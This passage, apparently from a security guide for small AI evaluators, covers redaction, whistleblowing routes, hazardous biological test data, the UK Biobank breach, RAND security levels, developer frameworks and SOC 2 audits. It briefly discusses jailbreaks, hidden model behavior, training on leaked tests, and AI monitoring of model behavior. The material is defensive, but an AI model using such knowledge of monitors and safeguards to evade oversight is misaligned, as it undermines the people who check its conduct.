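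Evaluators may also fail to question secrecy. METR assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether omitting this evidence was appropriate. Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, citing its small staff, its social ties to AI companies and Anthropic's power to withdraw its access. METR's later criticism of Anthropic's wording is some evidence against this view, but an evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to accept doubtful redactions.

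Need-to-know rules seem to aid safety when they limit how many people know something, but to endanger it when everyone who knows also depends on the project's success. Adding one independent reader to an evaluation team of five raises the number of people who could leak the results from five to six, but it also means someone with no stake in the results can ask why a finding is missing. The reader should see every proposed redaction with the developer's reason for it, and should be able to say publicly that a reason was inadequate without revealing the redacted information.

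### A protected reporting route

A protected reporting route lets someone pass confidential material to a person who can act on it, without breaking a promise of confidentiality. It should be open to fellows, contractors and operations staff as well as researchers. It should also cover concerns about the evaluator itself, such as an employee's belief that managers have softened a report to please a developer.

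Before an evaluator receives a developer's secrets, it needs an agreement that allows its staff to give relevant material to named recipients at both organizations, and to the government where a serious danger requires it. Without this clause, a researcher might have to break the contract to report a problem even to the evaluator's own board. The recipients need secure devices and permission to read the full evidence, because they can't judge a concern from a summary with the important parts removed.

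The policy should name at least two people who can receive reports, in case a report concerns one of them. An independent board member and an outside lawyer would suit a small nonprofit. The lawyer normally represents the organization, not the employee, so the policy should state this clearly and include an offer to pay for a short consultation with a different lawyer. The recipient should acknowledge a report within two days and give a reasoned answer by a fixed date, with a faster procedure if a model is about to launch. A researcher who disagrees with the answer should know which outside authority to approach next.

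Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. If only five people can read a model's transcripts, a report that quotes one must have come from one of them, and access logs may narrow it down further. Protection against retaliation therefore matters more than an anonymous reporting form. For a year after someone files a report, dismissing them, ending their contract or removing them from the project should require written reasons and approval from an independent board member. If security requires an administrator to cut off their access immediately, the board member can review the decision afterwards. The employee should get the reasons in writing, and IT should preserve the relevant emails and logs so that nobody can delete evidence during the dispute.

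Operations staff can maintain the policy, explain it during onboarding and check every few months that the contact details still work. They should not receive the reports, because they usually answer to the managers a report may criticize. The IT administrator shouldn't host the channel either, since whoever runs the email system can often read the messages. An outside law firm or a specialist reporting service could run it if it can store secret material safely. Several small evaluators could share the cost, provided each one's reports stay separate and the service has no other business with the developers they assess.

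In an urgent case, there may not be time to consult the board. If a researcher sees a model attacking a real company, they should first call whoever can stop the test, even if that person isn't cleared to know which model is involved. The researcher can give the machine's name and ask for a shutdown without mentioning the model's codename.

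## Controlling hazardous information: methods from biological laboratories and data archives

An evaluator that tests what models know about biology has to protect some of its files much longer than it protects a developer's plans, because instructions for making something dangerous can stay dangerous for decades, while a model's release date is secret only until the release. Laboratories that study deadly pathogens and archives that hold medical data have long experience with similar problems. The laboratories control who can reach each vial, and the archives let thousands of researchers analyze records without handing over a copy.

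### Hazardous information, trade secrets and personal data

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His catalog includes even spoilers and embarrassment, but here "hazardous information" means only true information that could enable serious harm.

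Bostrom distinguished several ways information can be dangerous. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard if a capable person could work out the details alone. Drawing attention to a fact that is already public can create an attention hazard, because an attacker has many possible methods to choose from and benefits from knowing which are most promising. A list of the questions on which a model gave the most useful help could therefore be an attention hazard, even if all the answers were already public.

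Labeling hazardous files is awkward because the labels can draw attention to them, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. He warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. An intruder who saw a folder called "most dangerous transcripts" would know where to start. Operations staff can give sensitive projects dull names and restrict access through the storage system.

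Bostrom also counted the loss of intellectual property as an information hazard. An evaluator should still treat trade secrets, personal data and hazardous information separately, because leaking each one harms different people, and the measures that reduce the harm differ too.

| | Trade secret | Personal data | Hazardous information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | How a developer trains its models | A patient's diagnoses | The answers to a test about pathogens |
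| Who suffers from a leak | The company that owns it | The person it describes | Members of the public, who may never hear of the leak |
| Who insists on protection | The owner, through a contract | Regulators, under privacy law | Often nobody outside the organization |
| What can make it safer to share | The passage of time | Removing names and other identifying details | Removing the dangerous details, which may be the useful part |

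Evaluators often produce hazardous information themselves. Their staff draft test questions about pathogens, compile the correct answers, describe how an attack might unfold, and collect transcripts from models without safeguards. The evaluator may hold the only copy, so no developer will ask whether it has deleted the files. Nobody can recall the files after a leak. Staff can reduce the risk by writing only as much detail into an answer key as scoring requires, and by deleting transcripts they no longer need to check a result.

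### How SecureBio handles its tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities and safeguards, has published its rules for assessing models. It asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or safety training, so its transcripts may contain answers that the public versions would refuse to give.

SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its public reports. It judges what is hazardous by checking a "refusal set" called BioTIER, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. A developer may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but can't have a result removed just because it is unfavorable. SecureBio also states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

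Several of SecureBio's rules protect its tests. It keeps some questions, called a holdout set, to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions that others have seen. If a model scored 80% on the shared questions and 55% on equally hard private ones, its developer might have trained it on the shared set. SecureBio also adds canary strings to its tests. These are pieces of text that would not occur anywhere else, so if one turns up on a public website, the test has probably leaked.

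When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it gives the developer overall statistics but not the solutions. SecureBio says this is meant to stop developers from tuning their models to particular questions, and it also limits how many organizations hold the answers. Contracts forbid developers from training on the tests. SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a developer broke this rule, though it doesn't explain how. If a developer's protections are inadequate, SecureBio may change the test or refuse to run it.

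These rules mostly concern what leaves SecureBio. They don't cover which of its staff can open the transcripts or who administers the computers that store them.

### What to publish about a biological evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests of AI in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). Under the proposal, evaluators would share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard.

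| Tier | Who may see it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Detailed methods, full analysis and complete descriptions of possible attacks |
| 3. Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific ways to exploit a model, its specialized training data and private test sets |

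A public report on a benchmark should include a sample question to give outsiders some idea of what the test measures, but it should leave out dangerous details such as the name of a virus.

The right tier for a file can depend on the test result. The name of the tested model normally belongs in the public tier, but the Forum advises against publishing it if the test reveals a serious weakness that someone could exploit. An administrator therefore can't choose a file's final tier when a project begins. It is safer to store all results in the strictest tier until a qualified researcher has read them, and then move them to a less strict one where possible.

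The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a model's vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works for a flaw in a model's safeguards, but less well for the dangerous answer that the flaw exposed, because fixing the model doesn't make people less vulnerable to biological harm. An evaluator should set separate review dates for the flaw and the answer.

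### The US select agent program

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together. A laboratory must register before it possesses any of these "select agents."

Each registered laboratory names a Responsible Official, who has the authority to act for the whole institution and must make sure it follows the rules. Because one person holds this duty, confusion about which department was in charge is not an excuse when something goes wrong. The official must be on site often enough to deal with problems promptly and must make sure someone inspects every registered room at least once a year. Alternates can take over when the official is away.

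Before a laboratory can give anyone access, the FBI must complete a security risk assessment of that person, checking for legal bars such as serious criminal convictions and for suspected links to terrorism. An approval lasts up to three years. The regulations define access to include the ability to gain possession of an agent, so a person with a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it.

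Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, watch for warning signs afterwards, and give staff a way to report worries about themselves or a colleague. A search of official records alone would not be enough. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before prosecutors charged him.

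Laboratories also keep inventories that record where each stored agent is, who removed it and when. But bacteria and viruses can be grown from a tiny sample, which a thief can take without changing the number of vials. Inventories also omit anything that nobody entered. In 2014, for example, workers clearing out a government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

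Federal inspectors may arrive without notice. Laboratories must report a theft or loss immediately, and breaking the rules can lead to fines or prison.

The program regulates organisms, toxins, and some genetic material that could produce them. Laboratories that hold these materials must also restrict related computer files to people who need them, and update access when someone's role changes. The program does not cover an AI evaluator that holds none of these materials, even if its transcripts contain hazardous information.

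### The Five Safes and secure data environments

Data archives have a different problem, because they exist to let outsiders use their contents. Many British archives follow the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. It directs an archive to consider five things before it grants access:

- **Projects:** whether the proposed research is an appropriate use of the data.
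- **People:** whether the researchers are trustworthy and properly trained.
- **Settings:** whether the place where they will work prevents unauthorized use.
- **Data:** whether the archive has removed enough identifying detail.
- **Outputs:** whether the results are safe to release.

In a secure data environment, researchers log in to computers that the archive controls, analyze the records there and take away only their results. Before a file leaves, a person or program does an output check to make sure it doesn't reveal anyone's records. A table showing that one person in a village has a rare disease could identify that person without giving a name. UK Biobank, a research charity, therefore tells researchers to suppress very small numbers and round the others.

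The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved researchers keep controlled-access genomic data on their own institutions' systems. Under stricter conditions that took effect on January 25, 2025, researchers who request or renew access must attest that those systems meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information outside government, or an equivalent international standard. The requirement also applies to any cloud company that stores the data for them. Each request names the lead scientist and the institution's IT director, who share responsibility for the data. The weakness is that NIH relies largely on what institutions report about themselves.

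The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, issued in July 2026, offers guidance on giving approved users access to genetic data. It centers on the Five Safes framework, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). By then, UK Biobank had lost control of its data despite having adopted the framework.

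### UK Biobank's data exposures

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers. The BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data.

In March 2026, The Guardian revealed that researchers had repeatedly posted UK Biobank participants' records online by accident. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes one exposed dataset with millions of hospital diagnoses, and their dates, for more than 400,000 people. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers had uploaded the data with it. UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to have such material taken down. Its chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), told participants that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will in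 14 years.

A more deliberate breach emerged on April 14, when an anonymous researcher reported that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. Staff examined more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer real records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank (2026) said in its Oversight Committee's report that it believed nobody had bought the data. The data contained no names or addresses, but the committee accepted that a determined person might identify someone by combining the records with other information.

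UK Biobank traced two of the listings to hospitals where, according to the lead researchers, people not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. It had no clear explanation for the third. The committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on the researchers' explanations and could verify little of what the hospitals said. It was also a committee of UK Biobank's own board, led by the chair of the charity's audit and risk committee, though it hired an independent expert who attended its interviews.

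UK Biobank had followed the Five Safes, at least on paper.

| Safe | UK Biobank's measure | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | It approved only health research in the public interest | The listed data came from approved projects |
| People | It vetted every registered researcher | Unregistered people reportedly used colleagues' accounts |
| Settings | Its contract required institutions to keep data secure | It couldn't see what happened on their computers |
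| Data | It removed names and other identifying details | Identifying a person remained difficult but possible |
| Outputs | It reviewed researchers' publications | Nobody checked the files they took off its platform |

The last gap allowed the April breach. UK Biobank had moved most research onto its own online platform in 2024 and marked its data files there as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their results. The block also did not stop someone from copying a data file's contents into a new file. UK Biobank believes the people behind the listings altered the data files and then exported them.

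UK Biobank had planned to add an output check. It estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and was buying an automated system that would not be ready until 2027. After the breach, it closed the platform on April 23, emailed 28,582 researchers and banned the institutions involved. It also wrote to about 425,000 participants, finishing on May 7. By May 22, 158 participants, about one in 2,700, had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

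The committee made nine recommendations, including a dedicated security team, faster reports to the board and outside security reviews. Under UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, researchers must also register their public code accounts and scan new code files before posting them on GitHub.

New controls on the platform can't recover data that researchers downloaded earlier. Until 2024, UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download records. Around 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their contracts ended. UK Biobank has a contractual right to audit them and plans to use it selectively, but an auditor can't prove that no copy survives on an old hard drive. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the breach to argue that archives need continuing oversight after they approve access, and the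 missing confirmations support that view.

Researchers also lost unfinished analyses when the platform closed, and worried about thesis deadlines. The platform did not reopen in September as planned. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that by October 22, an independent security company had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about a staged reopening on December 16. In Collins's *UKB-RAP* (2026), a notice to researchers, the chief executive said they would not be able to download results at first. Manual checks with limited capacity would come next, and then automated checks.

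### An administrator who may not read the transcripts

Suppose an AI evaluation organization with 30 employees stores 5,000 transcripts in which a model without safeguards answers questions about pathogens. Four researchers have permission to read them, but the IT administrator who manages the storage, accounts and backups does not.

An administrator who was told not to open the files would still have many ways to open them, such as adding themselves to the group of approved readers, resetting a researcher's login or restoring a backup to another folder. They might also see the text by accident, because software often copies part of a question into its error messages.

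The select agent program counts the ability to get access as access, so by its definition this administrator already has it. The evaluator could vet the administrator as strictly as it vets the researchers. It can't order an FBI risk assessment, but it can repeat its ordinary background checks, talk to the administrator about outside pressures, and make it easy for colleagues to raise concerns. This makes sense even if the administrator never needs to read a transcript, since being trustworthy and needing to know are separate conditions.

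The program also allows cleaners and repair workers without approval to enter an area where they could reach a select agent, but only if an approved person escorts them the whole time. An evaluator could similarly have one of the four researchers watch the administrator's screen during maintenance. This would be weaker protection than an escort in a laboratory, because a biologist who would notice a cleaner opening the freezer may not recognize a command that copies a folder.

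The data-archive model would put the transcripts in a closed environment where the four researchers can read but not download them. However, the administrator who builds the environment also controls those restrictions. UK Biobank similarly depended on the outside company that runs its platform. When UK Biobank investigated the breach, it had to get old activity logs from that company and warned that the logs might be incomplete.

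The evaluator needs to combine the two models and add client-side encryption, so that only the four researchers' laptops can decrypt the transcripts. The administrator can then back up, move and delete transcripts without being able to read them. Another person should have to approve any new software for those laptops, because the administrator could otherwise install a program that copies the text after decryption.

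This arrangement makes repairs harder because the administrator can't open a transcript to see why the scoring software failed. The evaluator can prepare a few harmless transcripts in the same format, about baking bread for instance, and have the administrator reproduce the fault with those. Error messages should include a transcript's number but not its text.

The administrator can still help find leaks. If every transcript contains a canary string, the administrator can search chat messages, shared folders and code for it without knowing anything about pathogens. A program can run the same search before researchers publish code, much as UK Biobank now requires. The search would miss a summary in different words or a file from which someone had deleted the string.

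Output checks need a person who can understand the material. Software can often detect the rows of personal records that UK Biobank has to protect, but an evaluator has to notice when an innocent-looking paragraph contains too much hazardous detail. Before a chart, quotation or draft report leaves the closed environment, a second approved researcher reads it and records whether it can be released. The administrator can set the system to release nothing without that record, but shouldn't make the decision.

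A small evaluator has few files to check. UK Biobank's estimate implies about one checker for every 357 researchers it emailed. At that rate, four researchers would need less than half an hour of checking a week. Transcripts about pathogens take more careful reading than tables of statistics, so the checking might realistically take five times as long, but two hours a week is still manageable.

### Which methods an evaluator can borrow

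An evaluator can easily copy the idea of a Responsible Official, a senior person who keeps the list of approved readers, decides disputed output checks and can stop a project. The administrator shouldn't hold this post, because the official checks the administrator's work. The leader of the evaluation shouldn't hold it either, because they will be eager to publish. In a staff of 30, the best choice might be the security lead or a board member with relevant experience, with a deputy for holidays. The official needs enough scientific help to recognize a hazard, but doesn't need to read all 5,000 transcripts.

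The official could also inspect the arrangements once a year. A useful inspection would include trying to open a transcript from an unapproved account and asking for the approval record for a file that recently left the environment. Without federal inspectors, the evaluator could invite someone from another evaluator to carry out the inspection, using the harmless transcripts.

Other methods are much weaker outside their original setting. An evaluator can dismiss an employee who copies a transcript, and perhaps sue, but it has no equivalent of the criminal penalties that protect select agents. It also can't learn what the FBI knows about an applicant. Contracts give it some power over outsiders, but every institution that broke UK Biobank's rules did so despite having a contract with it.

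Counting files is even less useful than counting vials, because a thief can copy a transcript without removing the original. An evaluator should keep a register of where it stores hazardous files, including backups and researchers' laptops, and use access logs to see who opened the files. It should also search for old copies that nobody put on the register, since they can be forgotten as the smallpox was.

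UK Biobank's method of tracing leaked data is more promising. Its analysts could match the participant codes in a seller's screenshot to the project that had received them. An evaluator that sends a set of test questions to two developers can put a different canary string in each copy. If one string later appears online, staff will know which copy to investigate.

Removing names from medical records preserves most of their value to researchers, but a transcript about pathogens with every dangerous detail removed may be useless for judging the model. A reviewer may still be able to check the scoring method from a partly redacted transcript, such as one that hides the organism's name, while the full text stays in the closed environment.

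Money is another difference. The Wellcome foundation provided £20 million to establish UK Biobank's platform, which is designed for tens of thousands of readers. A small evaluator can't afford anything similar, but it doesn't need to if only four people will read the material. A locked room with two laptops that never connect to the internet would provide much of the same protection, although someone would still have to update the laptops and make backups.

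### Secrecy and defensive research

People who develop vaccines, detect outbreaks or build safeguards for AI models also need to know what the models can do. If evaluators withhold their results, defenders may prepare for the wrong threat or repeat dangerous tests that others have already run. Mistakes in the tests can also go uncorrected because nobody outside sees the work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes much the same case about biological and chemical tests as Cotra makes about evidence about AI escaping human control. It supports STREAM, a checklist of what developers should report about their tests.

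The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that openness helps other researchers repeat studies, compare methods and trust the results. Its members and advisers disagreed about particular cases. Many experts wanted developers to publish the methods they use to bring out a model's full abilities during a test, but there was too little agreement to put those methods in the public tier. Some experts argued for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because such a claim can justify releasing the model, and publishing the evidence gives an attacker little if the claim is true. If the claim is false, outside reviewers may find the error before the public relies on it.

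The case for openness is much weaker for correct answers and working instructions. A vaccine researcher may need to know that models have improved at a certain type of laboratory problem, but rarely needs the transcript that would help someone misuse the knowledge. For the few defenders who do need it, the Forum's second tier offers access through trusted networks. But established experts tend to trust people they already know, so a capable researcher at a little-known university, or in a country with few connections to AI developers, may never be invited.

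Data archives have a fairer way to decide who gets access. Anyone with a suitable project can apply to UK Biobank under published rules, and approved researchers work inside its platform. An evaluator could publish similar rules and let approved outsiders read transcripts on its own machines, with the same output checks as its staff. Each visitor would add some risk, but far less than an emailed copy that the evaluator cannot recall. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised UK Biobank for choosing this kind of access and warned that treating every researcher as a risk would hold back the science.

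The evaluator should also record every request it refuses, with the reason, because a study that a defender couldn't carry out is harder to notice than a leak. The Responsible Official and an outside biologist can then review the refusals twice a year to see whether the rules are turning away the people most likely to use the results.

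## What security frameworks and audits require, and what they show

Before a developer gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model, it will want evidence that the evaluator's security controls exist and work. Four kinds of document can provide some of that evidence, and people often confuse them because they all mention the same controls.

| Document | What it is | What it can show | What it can't show |
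|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | A list of what an organization or industry should do | What an organization has promised | Whether anybody does it |
| Attestation | An outside auditor's opinion on an organization's controls | That someone independent compared the controls with a published standard | Anything about systems or dates the audit didn't cover |
| Security test | An attempt by specialists to break in | That a particular weakness exists | That there are no others |
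| Incident report | An account of something that went wrong | That a failure happened, and often how | How often such failures happen |

A security framework can require that a departing researcher lose access within three days. An auditor can confirm that staff have a checklist for this, and a tester can try to log in with a former employee's account. An incident report might describe a case in which a former employee did log in. A developer that has read only an evaluator's framework knows what the evaluator intends to do, but not whether its staff do it.

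### RAND's five levels

Much of the vocabulary in current frameworks comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. The report defined five security levels according to the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
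| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The levels concern the theft of model weights. An evaluator that uses a model through an API never holds the weights, so a claim to have reached SL3 would mean little unless the evaluator also said what it was protecting, such as keys or transcripts.

Developers have since adapted the scale. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum security level for each "critical capability level," a threshold at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+," according to a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the attackers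 RAND placed at SL3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. But Anthropic separates these recommendations from its own plans and states that it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that a careful developer that paused while others continued would lose its influence and leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The policy's mention of SL4 is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has reached that level or promised to.

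### Which insiders Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic also has its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 describes the ASL-3 Security Standard, which aims to protect model weights from most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and states that attack many targets at once. The standard does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

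RAND's third level includes insiders. ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones and any insider working for a state. A footnote defines a basic insider as someone with no access to the systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to those systems or can request it for a limited time.

"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill. An administrator of ordinary ability counts as sophisticated if they can request an hour's access to the weights, but a highly skilled hacker in the finance department counts as basic. The standard therefore excludes many of the people whose work this reference describes. Anthropic may still have controls on them, and the exclusion doesn't mean that it would tolerate a theft.

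Anthropic explained in the policy's list of changes that the biological threat it had in mind required large numbers of people to get a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) would achieve more easily than a theft. Because only a few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought those employees hardly changed the risk. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but much less convincing if the thief posts them online, since one dishonest employee could then give everyone an unguarded model.

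The 2026 policy keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and sets a far stricter goal for later. Once AI can automate most research, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry restrict even their most privileged staff, "up to and including the company's CEO." Anthropic itself plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models, and it will also need to monitor whoever administers those logs.

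### What current documents say about staff, access and vendors

The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. It also requires them to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources," according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for RUSI, a British defense research institute. Where appropriate, that includes access to a model's internal parts and to versions without safeguards. The terms "sufficient" and "appropriate" are vague, so a developer could cite its security duties as a reason to give less access.

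OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary under the code and the safety framework that California law requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* is more general and draws on member companies' publications and talks with their security experts. The Forum cautions that the advice may not suit every firm. For Anthropic, the table below combines the 2025 standard with an October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 controls, which Anthropic (2026) describes as non-binding.

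| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Several clearance levels, and training on insider risk | Screening and regular training for employees and contractors | Training that helps colleagues hold each other accountable |
| Insiders | A program that encourages staff to report risks | Monitoring for unusual activity | Monitoring, logs and labels on sensitive data |
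| Access to weights | Temporary, with a stated reason, a hardware key and another employee's approval | Approval by several people, with detailed logs | Two or more administrators for critical tasks |
| Permissions | Set by role | Regular review of who can use unreleased models | Accurate, current records of credentials and permissions |
| Devices | Only approved software runs, and outdated devices lose access | Part of its layered controls | Checks on the device as well as the user |
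| Outside parties | Written plans for meeting the standard in a partner's environment | Contractors covered by the personnel rules | Clear rules of use for outside testers |
| Outside checks | Sample-based audits of whether controls work, and expert attackers | SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification and penetration tests | Independent audits even where no rule requires them |

The documents agree on most of the principles in the table, but a manager applying them would have to supply most of the details. For example, no entry gives a deadline for closing a former employee's account, whereas METR's audit gives three days. OpenAI's wording is also sometimes loose. It says the granting of access to unreleased models "may be monitored and logged," which does not commit it to logging anything.

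The provisions also focus on models. OpenAI, for example, promises regular reviews of access to unreleased model parameters, but that promise doesn't cover access to an executive's email. Jasmine Wang, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said IT had never removed such access.

Anthropic's older list, from 2024, includes regular sweeps of its offices for hidden surveillance equipment. In 2026, the FBI accused an OpenAI engineer of planting a recording device in a conference room, which is the kind of equipment these sweeps are meant to find.

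The 2025 standard also gives a rare staffing figure. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At a nonprofit with 30 employees, that would be 1.5 to 3 people. METR's plan for a security lead and a full-time engineer falls within that range, although a small organization can't divide its work as finely as a large one.

### RUSI's framework for evaluator access

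Few of these provisions concern the security of an outside evaluator. Hurel and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a framework that RUSI published in May 2026 and Google supported financially. They consulted 39 people through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The participants included evaluators, AI engineers, security specialists and developers' staff. The framework covers companies and independent researchers that test closed models, but not government regulators.

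It sorts the risks of evaluator access into seven categories.

| Risk | What happens | A control the paper suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy of the model | Log and review evaluators' sessions |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about a model's development to build a similar one | Approve access only for those who need to know |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, perhaps by adding hidden behavior | None in its table of controls |
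| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the model's safeguards | Limit how long testers have access |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive information | Train staff and agree on how to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a login or key | Require hardware keys and least privilege |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts its authorized period, and someone exploits it | Make credentials expire, and use termination checklists |

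Operations and IT staff can do the most about the last three. Hurel and colleagues call credential compromise and access persistence "cross-cutting" because they make other attacks easier, regardless of what an evaluator is testing.

The paper then rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The types range from asking the model questions to changing its internal parts and using the computers it runs on. There are six types in the paper's summary, seven in its main list, and eight in the final matrix because it separates training data from evaluation data. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access.

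Changing a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while asking it questions and holding evaluation results carry the least. An ordinary evaluator mostly does those last two. But the matrix rates evaluation results high for accidental exposure, which fits METR's May 2026 incident well. The stolen METR key fits the row on asking questions, where credential compromise is rated medium.

The ratings are expert judgments, which the paper calls indicative, and they don't always agree with its other tables. One table groups API credentials with the tools and outside connections a model uses, and lists credential compromise as a risk for that group. The matrix marks that risk as not applicable to the group. An administrator who relied on the matrix alone could overlook the risk to API credentials.

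The evidence for some categories is also weak. The paper's example of access persistence is a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to anyone with the link, which was an accidental exposure. A better example, though of a different risk, is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. One person with legitimate access could give thousands of others an unguarded model in this way, a possibility that Anthropic plays down in its reasoning about insiders.

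Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for six of the seven risks and for weaponization, the use of a model to cause real harm. Of the 21 resulting groups of controls, they assign eight to developers, including all the technical ones, and make the other 13 joint responsibilities, leaving evaluators solely responsible for none.

This suits controls on the developer's own systems, such as credentials that expire automatically, but works poorly for an evaluator's laptops, email and stored transcripts. For instance, the table assigns hardware keys and least privilege to the developer, but only METR's staff can enforce them on METR's accounts. Joint duties can also go undone, as the connection check did in Irregular's tests. Two organizations that adopt the framework should write a name beside every joint control.

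### What METR's audit covered

SOC 2 is an auditing standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An organization describes its system and controls, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

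METR has a Type 1 report. Insight Assurance, an auditing firm in Tampa, Florida, signed its opinion on December 16, 2025, assessing METR as of August 1. It concluded that METR had described its platform fairly and designed suitable controls, which would give reasonable assurance of security "if its controls operated effectively." The auditor gave no opinion on whether they did, so the report does not show, for example, whether METR closed accounts within three days.

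The audit also covered only security, one of the standard's five categories. The others are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security overlaps with confidentiality because it includes keeping unauthorized people out. But METR's promises to developers are largely about confidentiality, so a developer might also want an auditor's opinion on that category.

The boundary of the system matters as much. The audit covered METR's production platform, including its testing servers, stored results, internal relay and web viewer, along with the tools for updating the platform and managing its secrets. It excluded developer sandboxes, where engineers try out code, and accounts outside production. It also assumed that Amazon's own controls worked.

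Both of METR's published 2026 incidents came months after the date of the audit. The theft in March began on a researcher's personal server, which was not part of the production platform. The exposure in May began with a public transcript viewer. The audit describes a web viewer that users could reach only through METR's VPN, so the public viewer was probably a separate service or a later addition.

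Neither incident contradicts the auditor's opinion, which covered only the design of one system on one day. But a developer who had read the audit carefully would have learned little about where METR's next problems arose. The report restricts its use to METR, its partners and others who understand such audits and their limitations. Someone who saw only a "SOC 2" badge on a website would not know about these limits on the audit's scope and use.

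### What a Type 2 report would add

For a Type 2 report, the auditor would ask for records from the whole period. To check the three-day rule, they could compare the date each person left with the time an administrator closed that person's accounts. They could also ask for each quarterly access review and check that staff had made the changes it called for. The report would list the tests and any exceptions, so a developer could see, for example, that METR had taken nine days to close one account, and ask why.

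METR made other promises that an auditor could test in the same way, because each should leave dated evidence. Staff were to install critical security updates within three days and others within seven, test the incident response plan every year, and keep malware logs for at least a year.

Auditors usually check a sample when an action happens often. Suppose administrators make hundreds of access changes in a year and get 2% of them wrong. An auditor who examines 25 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.98²⁵). At a small nonprofit, few enough people leave that an auditor can check every departure, but if nobody leaves during the audit period, the auditor can't test how the organization handles departures.

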